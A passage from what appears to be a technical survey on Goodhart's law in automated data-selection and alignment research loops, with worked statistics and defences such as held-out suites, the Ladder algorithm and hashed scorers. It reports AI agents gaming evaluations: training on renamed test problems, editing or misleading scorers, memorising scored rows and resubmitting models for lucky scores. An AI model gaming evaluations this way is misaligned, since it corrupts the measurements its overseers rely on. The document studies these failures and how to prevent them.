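Data can also do harm by leaving things out. Web text already overrepresents people in rich Western countries, and filters can make the imbalance worse. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the earlier research. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that quality filters that used Wikipedia and similar sources as examples of good text favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. In 2024, Lucy and colleagues found that such filters often exclude whole communities and topics. The same year, Hong and colleagues found that the standard image filter in DataComp, the image-and-caption project that preceded *DataComp-LM*, also removed material about some groups more often than others.

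Such a filter can raise the overall score even when the benchmark includes questions about the affected group. Suppose 2% of the test questions concern one community, and a new filter lowers accuracy on them from 60% to 40%. This lowers the overall score by 0.4 points. If accuracy on the other questions rises by half a point, the overall score still goes up and the search adopts the filter. If the benchmark has no questions about the community, the loss doesn't affect the score. Kang and colleagues warn that datasets chosen by agents may "amplify biases" and lose underrepresented examples, though they did not measure either effect.

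More recently, Stranisci and colleagues examined about 73,000 English web sentences that at least one of four filters for harmful text had flagged. A list of sexual words that the creators of the C4 web collection had used flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often than those mentioning people who are not transgender (3.5% compared with 5.7%).

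Every sentence in this comparison had already failed at least one filter, so the percentages show which filter catches which sentences, not how much of all web writing about a group the filters remove. The team also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That share is probably not typical, because the team deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, but it suggests that the filters discard a good deal of harmless text.

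### Adding safety to the score

The natural objection is that developers can measure harm and include it. If H₁ is a harm they know how to test for, the search can maximise

S′(π) = S(π) − λH₁(π)

where λ is the number of points of S they would give up to reduce the harm by one point. In the medical example, A beats C if λ is above 3/11, or about 0.27. Below that, the search still chooses the dataset with the most dangerous advice, so even a perfect measurement of harm leaves the developer to decide how much it matters.

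This is a good remedy for harms that somebody has measured. Emergent misalignment is a reason to expect wider benefits. If training on bad car advice makes a model malicious in general, a few general questions can reveal it without anyone having to guess which part of the data was responsible. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same 44 prompts to detect misalignment from many different datasets.

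The remedy is weaker when the misbehaviour depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in various proportions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of the mixture. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 25.0%. A search that used the standard questions as its safety score would give all these mixtures nearly perfect scores. Adding the Python prompt to the test would catch this case, but the researchers knew to try it only because they knew what was in the data.

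Screening the data as well as the model does not catch every harmful effect. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

A developer also has to think of a harm before measuring it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Before 2025, a team selecting programming data would have had little reason to ask its model about Nazis. Safety work also has this limit. Automated researchers at Anthropic reduced ten known failures by optimising safety benchmarks, but Anthropic acknowledges that the training may have damaged important capabilities it did not measure.

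The earlier formula still applies to any unmeasured harm H₂, but ρ is now the correlation between H₂ and the new score S′. Adding H₁ to the score can raise or lower that correlation. If H₁ and H₂ have a common cause, such as a generally malicious model, penalising H₁ also reduces H₂. But if a developer measures toxicity by counting words on a list like the one Stranisci and colleagues tested, the search can improve its safety score by discarding harmless writing about transgender people.

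## Goodhart's law in automated research loops

Goodhart's law began as a warning to central bankers. If past figures show a steady link between the amount of money in an economy and how much people spend, a government may try to control spending by controlling the amount of money. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper in 1976, in a collection from a conference held in Sydney the year before.

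The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, because a relationship can weaken under pressure and still leave the measure with some use. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart added that authorities who set a target have a reason to claim success and may choose to overlook manipulation. A company that advertises its benchmark results is in a similar position.

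### Four ways to break a measure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy measure. Each has a rough counterpart in data selection.

| Form | What goes wrong | Case in data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. | Codex's best mix in Curation-Bench lost almost a point when the agent changed the random seed. |
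| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases, where the link seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. | BETR's data for ten standard benchmarks produced the best models on those ten but not on 39 others. |
| Causal | Somebody raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. | Learning the answer format probably accounted for more than half of DataMaster's gain on GPQA. |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the measure. | Claude Opus 4.6 trained on HumanEval problems after renaming the functions. |

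The regressional case is the most common and the least alarming. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, since no measure is exact, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat. Both are right, because the winning score is too high but the shrinkage formula can correct it. The top scorer is still the best choice if the noise follows a bell curve. Goodhart might not have recognised this as the same phenomenon, since the relationship between the measure and the target hasn't collapsed.

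BETR fits the extremal form less well than the table suggests. The method found data for ten benchmarks, as the Apple team intended, and the models did well on them. Much of the reversal is specialisation, and it becomes a Goodhart failure only if somebody treats the average on those ten benchmarks as a measure of general ability. Curation-Bench has a clearer example of the extremal form. High loss was a good sign only up to a point, and Claude Code's best policy favoured examples on which the model had a high loss but left out those with the very highest.

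If an agent edits the scoring program, more test questions, more seeds and a better estimate of the noise will not correct the false score, because the error is not statistical. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such behaviour to the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. The breeders wanted money, not to harm the government, and an agent instructed to maximise a score likewise needs no malicious motive to edit the program. The risk depends on whether the agent can write to the scoring program at all.

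Some harmful results don't fit any of the four forms of Goodhart's law. For example, if a model's medical exam score was never related to how often it gives dangerous advice, optimising for the score can't have broken a relationship between them.

### When a higher score is a worse sign

Whether a harder search still helps depends partly on the *tails* of two distributions, meaning how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Extreme values almost never occur in a bell curve, which has light tails, while very large values in a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law are uncommon but still frequent enough to matter.

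El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), using the model

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Here ξ can include leaked test questions or any other error, as well as luck. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest values of M, a higher M goes with a *lower* G.

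In an invented example, a data policy's true advantage over a baseline is 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, with probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4.5% and 0.5%, so the average is 0.355 points. Each policy's score is its true advantage plus an error.

Suppose first that the error is light-tailed and has the same distribution as the true advantage. The two are then interchangeable, so on average each contributes half of any score, and a policy with a higher score always has a higher expected advantage. A policy that scores 2 has an expected advantage of 1, and a policy that scores 6 has an expected advantage of 3.

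Now make the error heavy-tailed, with the probability of an error of e points proportional to 1/(e + 1)². An error of 9 points is only a hundredth as common as no error, but it does happen. A score of 2 can arise in three ways, with these relative weights:

- advantage 2, error 0: 0.045 × 1 = 0.045
- advantage 1, error 1: 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.0625
- advantage 0, error 2: 0.70 × 1/9 = 0.0778

The expected advantage is (2 × 0.045 + 1 × 0.0625) / 0.1853 = 0.82. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

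| Score | Expected advantage, light-tailed error | Expected advantage, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.49 |
| 10 | Cannot occur | 0.43 |
| 20 | Cannot occur | 0.39 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a policy's expected advantage is highest at a score of 2. Above that, a higher score most likely reflects a larger error, and the expected advantage falls back towards 0.355, the value for a policy picked at random. A search with 20 attempts has about a 71% chance of finding at least one policy that scores 10 or more. It would then choose that policy and lose most of the benefit of searching.

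The result reverses if the true advantage has the heavier tail. If the two distributions were swapped, a policy that scored 10 would have an expected true advantage of 9.57 points and an expected error of only 0.43, so a long search for rare, excellent policies would be well worthwhile.

Data selection can produce rare, large errors when a dataset contains leaked test questions, and rare, large gains when it teaches a missing skill, as in DataMaster's rise from 9% to 49% in school arithmetic. A test scored out of 100 cannot have a true power-law error, but rare, large errors still occur within its range. A sudden jump in the score is therefore a reason to look at the data, since the size of the jump does not distinguish a leak from a real gain.

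The example also assumes that the error is independent of the true advantage, so the expected advantage never drops below average. It could drop below average if whatever raised the error also damaged the model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes Goodhart's law formally without assuming independence.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The premise is reasonable for data searches too, because nobody knows the tail of the error distribution beforehand. But a developer who tests on other benchmarks may notice afterwards that a dataset is bad, and can discard it. The paper is mainly concerned with an irreversible loss of control over AI, which would be too late to fix once noticed.

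### An early example with reward models

Much of the early evidence on over-optimisation in language models came from reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to score another model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

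Gao and colleagues give answer length as a possible cause of such failures. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial failures, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a scorer, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. PostTrainBench has since found agents manipulating scorers.

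Developers often try to limit over-optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's predictions have moved from the original's. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a later paper cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that this penalty does not solve the problem when errors in the reward have heavy tails. Even a small move that the penalty allows can be enough to reach a very large error.

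### What automation changes

People tuned data against benchmarks long before agents could do it, as with the *DataComp-LM* filter. Automation makes some parts of this process riskier.

Agents can make many more attempts on the same test set than human researchers can. This matters less when the noise in the scores is light-tailed, because the upward bias in the best score then grows slowly with the number of attempts. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, each extra attempt is another chance to select a dataset that contains leaked test data.

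Automated research agents also have more ways to act. An agent that can only change the proportions of five known sources is unlikely to produce a huge error. An agent with web search and a terminal might download the test questions or alter the scorer, which may happen rarely but has an enormous effect on the score. Wider access therefore probably gives the errors a heavier tail, and more attempts make the search more likely to reach it.

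People also look at less of the work in an automated loop. A researcher who spends a week building a dataset will probably read some of it, but an agent can build several overnight and report a score for each. A strange choice that a person would have questioned then goes into the next round.

With a shared memory like DataMaster's or an outer loop like Autodata's, an early mistake that raises the score can become part of the method that later rounds build on. Rerunning the whole search might not expose the mistake. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failure modes, so agreement between searches may only reflect a shared weakness.

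### Optimising an agent twice

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested whether gains from one search survive when new tasks arrive. They optimised the software around a language model rather than its training data, but used a similar research loop.

All the agents used GPT-5.5 and began with the same instructions, tools and code. Three optimisers tried to improve this starting agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. GEPA rewrote only the agent's instructions, while Meta Harness edited its code. RELAI-VCL, the team's own system, could change almost anything but rejected changes that broke tasks the agent could already do. Each optimiser had 200 practice runs. The researchers then added ten new tasks, tested the agents again, and gave each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22 tasks.

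The table shows how many attempts succeeded, with two attempts per task. The published results combine old and new tasks, so the middle column gives the successes on all 22 tasks minus those on the original 12. This assumes that the same attempts count in both totals, as the separate figure for RELAI-VCL suggests.

| Agent | 12 original tasks, after first search | 10 new tasks, before second search | All 22 tasks, after second search |
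|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

Compared with the starting agent, GEPA gained two successes on the tasks it had practised and lost three on new ones. Either change could be luck, but GEPA's instructions are stronger evidence of overfitting. They had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three named tasks, with file paths and advice on what the checking program would look for. These lessons were unlikely to help with unrelated tasks. In the second search, GEPA added lessons for two more tasks, only one of them new, and its score recovered.

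Wang and colleagues credit RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against breaking old tasks. The rule is sensible, but Meta Harness had no such rule and did slightly better on the new tasks after the first search. Its changes were general repairs, such as better detection of when a command had finished. The lack of a rule more plausibly explains why Meta Harness got worse in the second search. The ranking of the optimisers is much less certain than the contrast between notes on particular tasks and general repairs, because there was only one search per optimiser and the team was testing its own product.

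### A search whose gains carried over

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had a much better outcome. In this work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), lying under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

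Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and data, and wrote down its plan before seeing any result. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

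Each problem had three to five benchmarks in its search suite. For each benchmark b, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 43%. If one benchmark does not improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

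The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. More importantly, the gains held up in three further checks. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the failure in the target model over several turns of conversation.

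Petri is the best of these tests because the researchers didn't use it to choose anything, whereas they used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit. Some gains also look smaller on Petri. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10, the best method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn audits. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7.

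### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several searches, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

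The people never saw a score and could not revise, which was a serious disadvantage. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the winner's curse also inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct contest. A person with 150 attempts might have done far better, but few laboratories would pay for them at $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent. The comparison is good evidence that cheap, repeated feedback is valuable, but much weaker evidence about whether the agents had better ideas.

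### Why this search did not overfit

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two benchmarks from the usual suite, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and made the other worse by 11.9%.

They repeated the test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on measures they had not optimised. The agents, the training budget and most of the rules were the same as in the main study, so the narrow target is the most likely reason for the difference. BETR's results with 39 varied targets support this explanation.

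The researchers also anticipated that a model could appear very safe by refusing nearly everything, so they checked that it still answered harmless requests. Among the methods that one jailbreak team tried, those that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap on the team's benchmark, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In a separate week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed the check because it refused too much. The best submission that passed got 21.6. Without the check, the search would have selected a less helpful model, and the reported gain would have been more than twice as large.

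Secrecy also helped. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks in their search suite but could not see the questions, and file permissions blocked access to the held-out data. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which describes the winner's curse. In some of the other attempts, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

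The search may also have stopped before the score became misleading. For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
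| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Raising the score is safer at the low end, since moving from the bottom to the middle brought nearly all the improvement and moving from the middle to the top brought little or none. The benefit levels off without clearly reversing, which looks more like the light-tailed case than the heavy-tailed one. But four methods on each of two problems are too few to show what would happen after thousands more attempts.

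### What remains untested

The held-out benchmarks differed in how closely they resembled the tests used in the search. For prompt injection, the setting really changed, since the agents had optimised ordinary text tasks and the hidden test used an agent with tools. For power seeking, the hidden test only used other games from a benchmark already in the search suite. Each held-out benchmark also measured only the failure the agents were trying to fix, so a good result could not rule out harm elsewhere.

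The winning methods very probably had the side effect of making the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered general ability, but their test had 200 questions on following instructions and could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on those questions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but no single fall was large enough to fail the test. If training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand.

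Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also say they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

A more basic difficulty in applying the study to data selection is that the agents could change the training method as well as the data. In a follow-up on sycophancy, the researchers restricted what the agents could change.

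| What the agents could choose | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public data only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus training the model to match its own output probabilities | 18.7% |
| Any permitted data and method | 26.4% |

On sycophancy, choosing data alone achieved less than a quarter of the full result. Most of the success came from being free to do more than choose data, which systems like DataMaster are not. This was one problem, one small model and one search per row, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

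Another experiment suggests that data alone can sometimes do much more. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could do so only by creating training data. After more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's Petri alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri could not serve as the independent test that made the main result convincing.

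## Procedures that make the signal safer to use

Petri stopped being an independent test of the data once an agent had optimised its score. A developer can keep an independent test by dividing the available benchmarks into three suites before a search begins. The agent sees scores from the *search suite* and revises its policies to raise them. The developer uses the *acceptance suite* to decide which of the leading policies to keep, then runs the *final suite* once, on the policy it intends to use.

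### Why the suites must stay separate

A search can reduce validation error almost to zero without finding a better method. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw only the validation error of each method. Over 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One withheld model is a small test, but if the method had become 200 times as accurate, the estimate for that model should have improved too.

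*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in data selection. Agents chose 384 of 3,840 reasoning examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model, guided by the model's score on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Late in the search, the best 2024 score rose from 47.78% to 54.44%, while the selected model's score on the 2025 competition fell from 46.67% to 41.11%. Each figure averages three searches, and a year's AIME has 30 problems, so the rise amounts to six problems in total and the fall to five, and both could be luck. The final policy still beat random selection, which scored 33.33% on the 2025 problems, but the 2025 scores are no evidence that the later rounds were worth running.

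If a team sees a poor score on the held-out suite, changes the policy and tests again, the suite has become part of the search and no longer provides an independent test. Ding and colleagues therefore require fresh held-out tests for any revision prompted by held-out results. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes a search for ways to make agents use fewer tokens, has a stricter rule. A candidate that fails the held-out test is rejected, and the agents do no further optimisation in response. A score labelled "held-out" can still be a search score in the sense used here. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a study of wireless networks, the agent's program uses a "held-out" score to decide whether to keep or discard every change.

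The main drawback is that dividing the test questions three ways makes each suite noisier. The benefit of the extra division may also be small in a short search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) set aside a tenth of the labelled data in Kaggle-style contests to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final entry. A separate program scored every entry against answers the agents could not see. After 72 hours, the agents' average percentile rank was 76.0, compared with 56.3 when agents picked their own validation data and reported their own scores. Choosing the final entry on the second tenth instead of the first made only a marginal difference. Nearly all the benefit came from scoring every entry in the same way, outside the agents' control.

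### Reruns and a threshold based on noise

Separate suites do not show how much of a score came from a lucky seed. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a check for this into a system that develops spacecraft control software. They measure the noise between seeds, rerun the agent's best version with new seeds, and require it to win by a fixed margin. They then remove the agent's edits one at a time to see which matter. For a data policy with five changes, removing each in turn would take at least five more training runs, but could expose changes the agent kept only because of a lucky score. Their own results exceeded the noise by many standard deviations, so they are an easy test of the method. Gains from data selection are often much closer to the noise.

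The power-control study accepts a change only if it improves the score by more than 0.0005, a margin based on repeated identical runs. A fixed margin ignores the number of attempts, however. Suppose k policies are no better than the baseline and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that any of them passes. The threshold is then

baseline + zσ, where Φ(z)^k = 0.95

With one policy z is 1.64, with ten it is 2.57 and with thirty it is 2.93. If σ is 0.3 points, a policy must beat the baseline by 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 points respectively. The formula holds for seed noise even if the agent adapts to earlier scores, because the noise in each run is independent. It fails if the agent can try several seeds and submit the best, as Codex did in Curation-Bench.

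Averaging four runs halves the seed noise but takes four times the compute, so it makes sense to rerun only the leading candidates. A partial remedy that takes less compute is to average the scores of several *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved near the end of one run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying either the starting parameters or the order of the data. Across benchmarks, the variation between a run's last checkpoints closely tracked the variation between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On a 30-task average, using averaged checkpoints also raised the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3%. Neither method removes luck in the choice of test questions, which only new questions can reveal.

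### Limiting what each score reveals

An agent cannot fit small quirks of a test if the feedback hides them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm on this principle for machine learning contests:

1. Choose a step size and start with no best score.
2. Score each new entry privately on the hidden questions.
3. If the score beats the last reported best by more than the step size, round it to the nearest step and report it as the new best.
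4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, instead compares two sets of questions. The agent can use the open set freely, and the algorithm controls access to the hidden one:

1. Choose a threshold and a budget, and add a little random noise to the threshold.
2. Score each entry on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, with fresh noise added for each entry, report the open score. The agent learns only that the two roughly agree.
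4. If they differ by more, report the hidden score plus some noise, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The table shows how both algorithms handle five invented policies. The Ladder has a step size of 1 point and uses only the hidden scores. The reusable holdout has a threshold of about 2 points.

| Policy | Open score | Hidden score | Ladder reports | Threshold with noise | Reusable holdout reports |
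|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 50 | 1.8 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 51 | 2.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 54.9 | 51.1 | 51 | 1.9 | 51.4 (51.1 plus noise of 0.3) |
| 5 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 53 | 2.2 | 53.1 |

Policy 4 has the best open score, but it overfits. Under the Ladder, the agent learns only that policy 4 did not set a new best. The reusable holdout reports a score for policy 4 that is 3.5 points below its open score, and uses one unit of the holdout's budget.

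Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from how much two entries' results differ across the questions. They tried the majority-vote trick, with random answers and 4,000 hidden labels, on both the Ladder and ordinary scoring. Ordinary scoring soon became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among the same number of random entries. They also replayed 1,785 real Kaggle entries through the Ladder, and the top ten barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does not distort a sound ranking, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice.

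The Ladder's formal guarantee is weak for small tests. With 40 entries and 448 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a margin of about 42 points at a 5% risk, even with the best step size. Bertran and colleagues get a better bound by combining yes-or-no feedback with a limit on the number of improvements. If the search stops after at most five improvements in 40 attempts, the fifth could have happened at only C(39, 4) = 82,251 different combinations of points in the search. Allowing each improvement a fifth of the 5% risk gives

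√(ln(2 × 82,251 / 0.01) / (2 × 448)) = 13.6 points

compared with 18.5 points for unrestricted yes-or-no feedback. In their own experiments, with at least 5,000 validation examples per task, a tighter calculation gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points.

The evidence for the reusable holdout comes from synthetic data with 10,000 hidden examples and unpredictable labels. Choosing 500 variables using an ordinary holdout produced a reported accuracy of over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout gave a valid estimate to within its 4-point threshold, which is too coarse for comparing data policies that differ by half a point.

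Both methods fail if the agent has another way to see the hidden questions. They also weaken when several agents search in parallel with separate feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that its guarantee for the Ladder requires a number of test examples proportional to the number of accounts a participant holds. Cooperating agents should therefore share one Ladder. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) takes a simpler approach, which is to leave the search unrestricted and test the frozen results once at the end. This gives an unbiased final score but does not stop the agent from using rounds to pursue changes that scored well only by chance.

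### Benchmarks with more signal than noise

Heineman and colleagues use a ratio to measure how well a benchmark separates datasets, relative to the noise in its scores:

signal-to-noise ratio = ((highest score − lowest score) / mean score) / (standard deviation of last checkpoints / their mean)

The highest and lowest scores come from models trained on different data with similar computing budgets. Suppose such models score between 40 and 46 on one benchmark, and the scores of a run's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the models' mean score and the checkpoints' mean score are both 43, the ratio is 12. If another benchmark has the same means but a range of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1, its ratio is 3.

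Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small-model results correctly predicted which of two datasets was better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Neither the signal nor the noise alone was a good predictor of this accuracy. Using only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised the accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Subjects with low ratios also tended to have faulty questions. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

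Measuring the loss on the right answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of counting correct answers had a larger effect. On GSM8K, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and the share of correct choices from 46.0% to 76.7%. The researchers' definition applies the same metric to the small and large models, so the 76.7% shows only that a small model's loss predicts a large model's loss. It does not show which dataset will produce a model that solves more problems, and Magnusson and colleagues found that a similar change did not help predict this on two mathematics benchmarks.

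A team that already trains small models on several datasets can measure the ratio with little extra work. But a high ratio does not mean that a benchmark measures the right thing. Leaked questions can also produce a wide range of scores, and dropping noisy subjects means selecting data for fewer subjects. A developer can reduce this risk by using high-ratio benchmarks for the search and keeping the full range of subjects in the acceptance and final suites.

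### Varied targets with minimum scores

BETR's 39 varied targets produced good results on ten benchmarks outside the set, so variety in the search suite offers some protection against narrow gains. An average can still hide a loss on one ability. A developer can prevent this by maximising the average only among policies that meet a minimum on each protected ability j:

s_j(π) ≥ b_j − t_j

where b_j is the baseline's score and t_j is the largest acceptable drop. *SoL-Pi* applies such a rule in two steps. Every measure of ability must stay within a tolerance fixed in advance, and only then does an improvement in efficiency count. The agent cannot change the measures or the tolerances. In Curation-Bench, a minimum set 1 point below random selection would have rejected the Claude Code policy that scored 33.74, because it fell by about 1.8 points on MMMU.

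It is unclear whether that rejection would have been right, since the drop may have been noise, and each added minimum makes a rejection caused by noise more likely. If noise alone causes a harmless policy to fail each of eight independent minimums 5% of the time, it fails at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Bringing this down to 5% means widening each tolerance from 1.64 to 2.49 standard deviations. A real drop of 2.49 standard deviations would then go undetected half the time. Detecting such drops more reliably requires a larger test for each protected ability, so minimums work best for a short list of abilities that the developer would refuse to trade away.

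### Protecting the scorer and keeping records

None of these statistical methods helps if the agent can alter the score. In the power-control study, the agent may edit only one file, and the program checks a hash of the scoring code in every round. A model that breaks the task's rules produces an error instead of a score, so the agent can't keep that model. These checks take almost no computation.

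Even with a frozen scorer, the answers need to be out of the agent's reach, as they were for the automated alignment researchers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project on recordings of Quran recitation in which one frontier agent memorised the rows that the frozen metric used for scoring. Another kept its methods general even when this lowered its score, and both behaved consistently across runs. A comparison by score alone would have favoured the agent that memorised.

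Contamination checks should come before training, so that nobody is tempted to keep a dataset because leaked test questions raised its score. Kang and colleagues refuse to train on any dataset with exact or long matching passages from the test. They also save the selection program, the list of chosen examples, the audit, the scores and the agent's notes for every round. A reviewer with these records and a log like DataMaster's, which shows where each file came from, can trace a sudden jump in score to the dataset that caused it. The reviewer can then catch a paraphrased test set that text matching missed, if the source's description mentions the benchmark.

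Somebody has to review the records for them to be useful. Automated review helps but misses a good deal, since the best monitor in HackBench found 73% of hacking commands on average. Reviewers can also compare each score with a prediction made before the run, as in CaliMem, and look more closely at scores far above the prediction. Ding and colleagues also have a separate model analyse each result without seeing the hypothesis behind it. This should reduce bias towards the search agent's hypothesis, though they did not test that feature by itself.

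### Reading the data and testing behaviour

People are poor judges of how much a text will improve a model, as the *DataComp-LM* annotations showed, so a reader should look for specific faults such as dangerous advice, leaked answers or a missing community. If a share f of the examples has a fault that the reader would recognise, a random sample of m examples contains at least one with probability

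1 − (1 − f)^m

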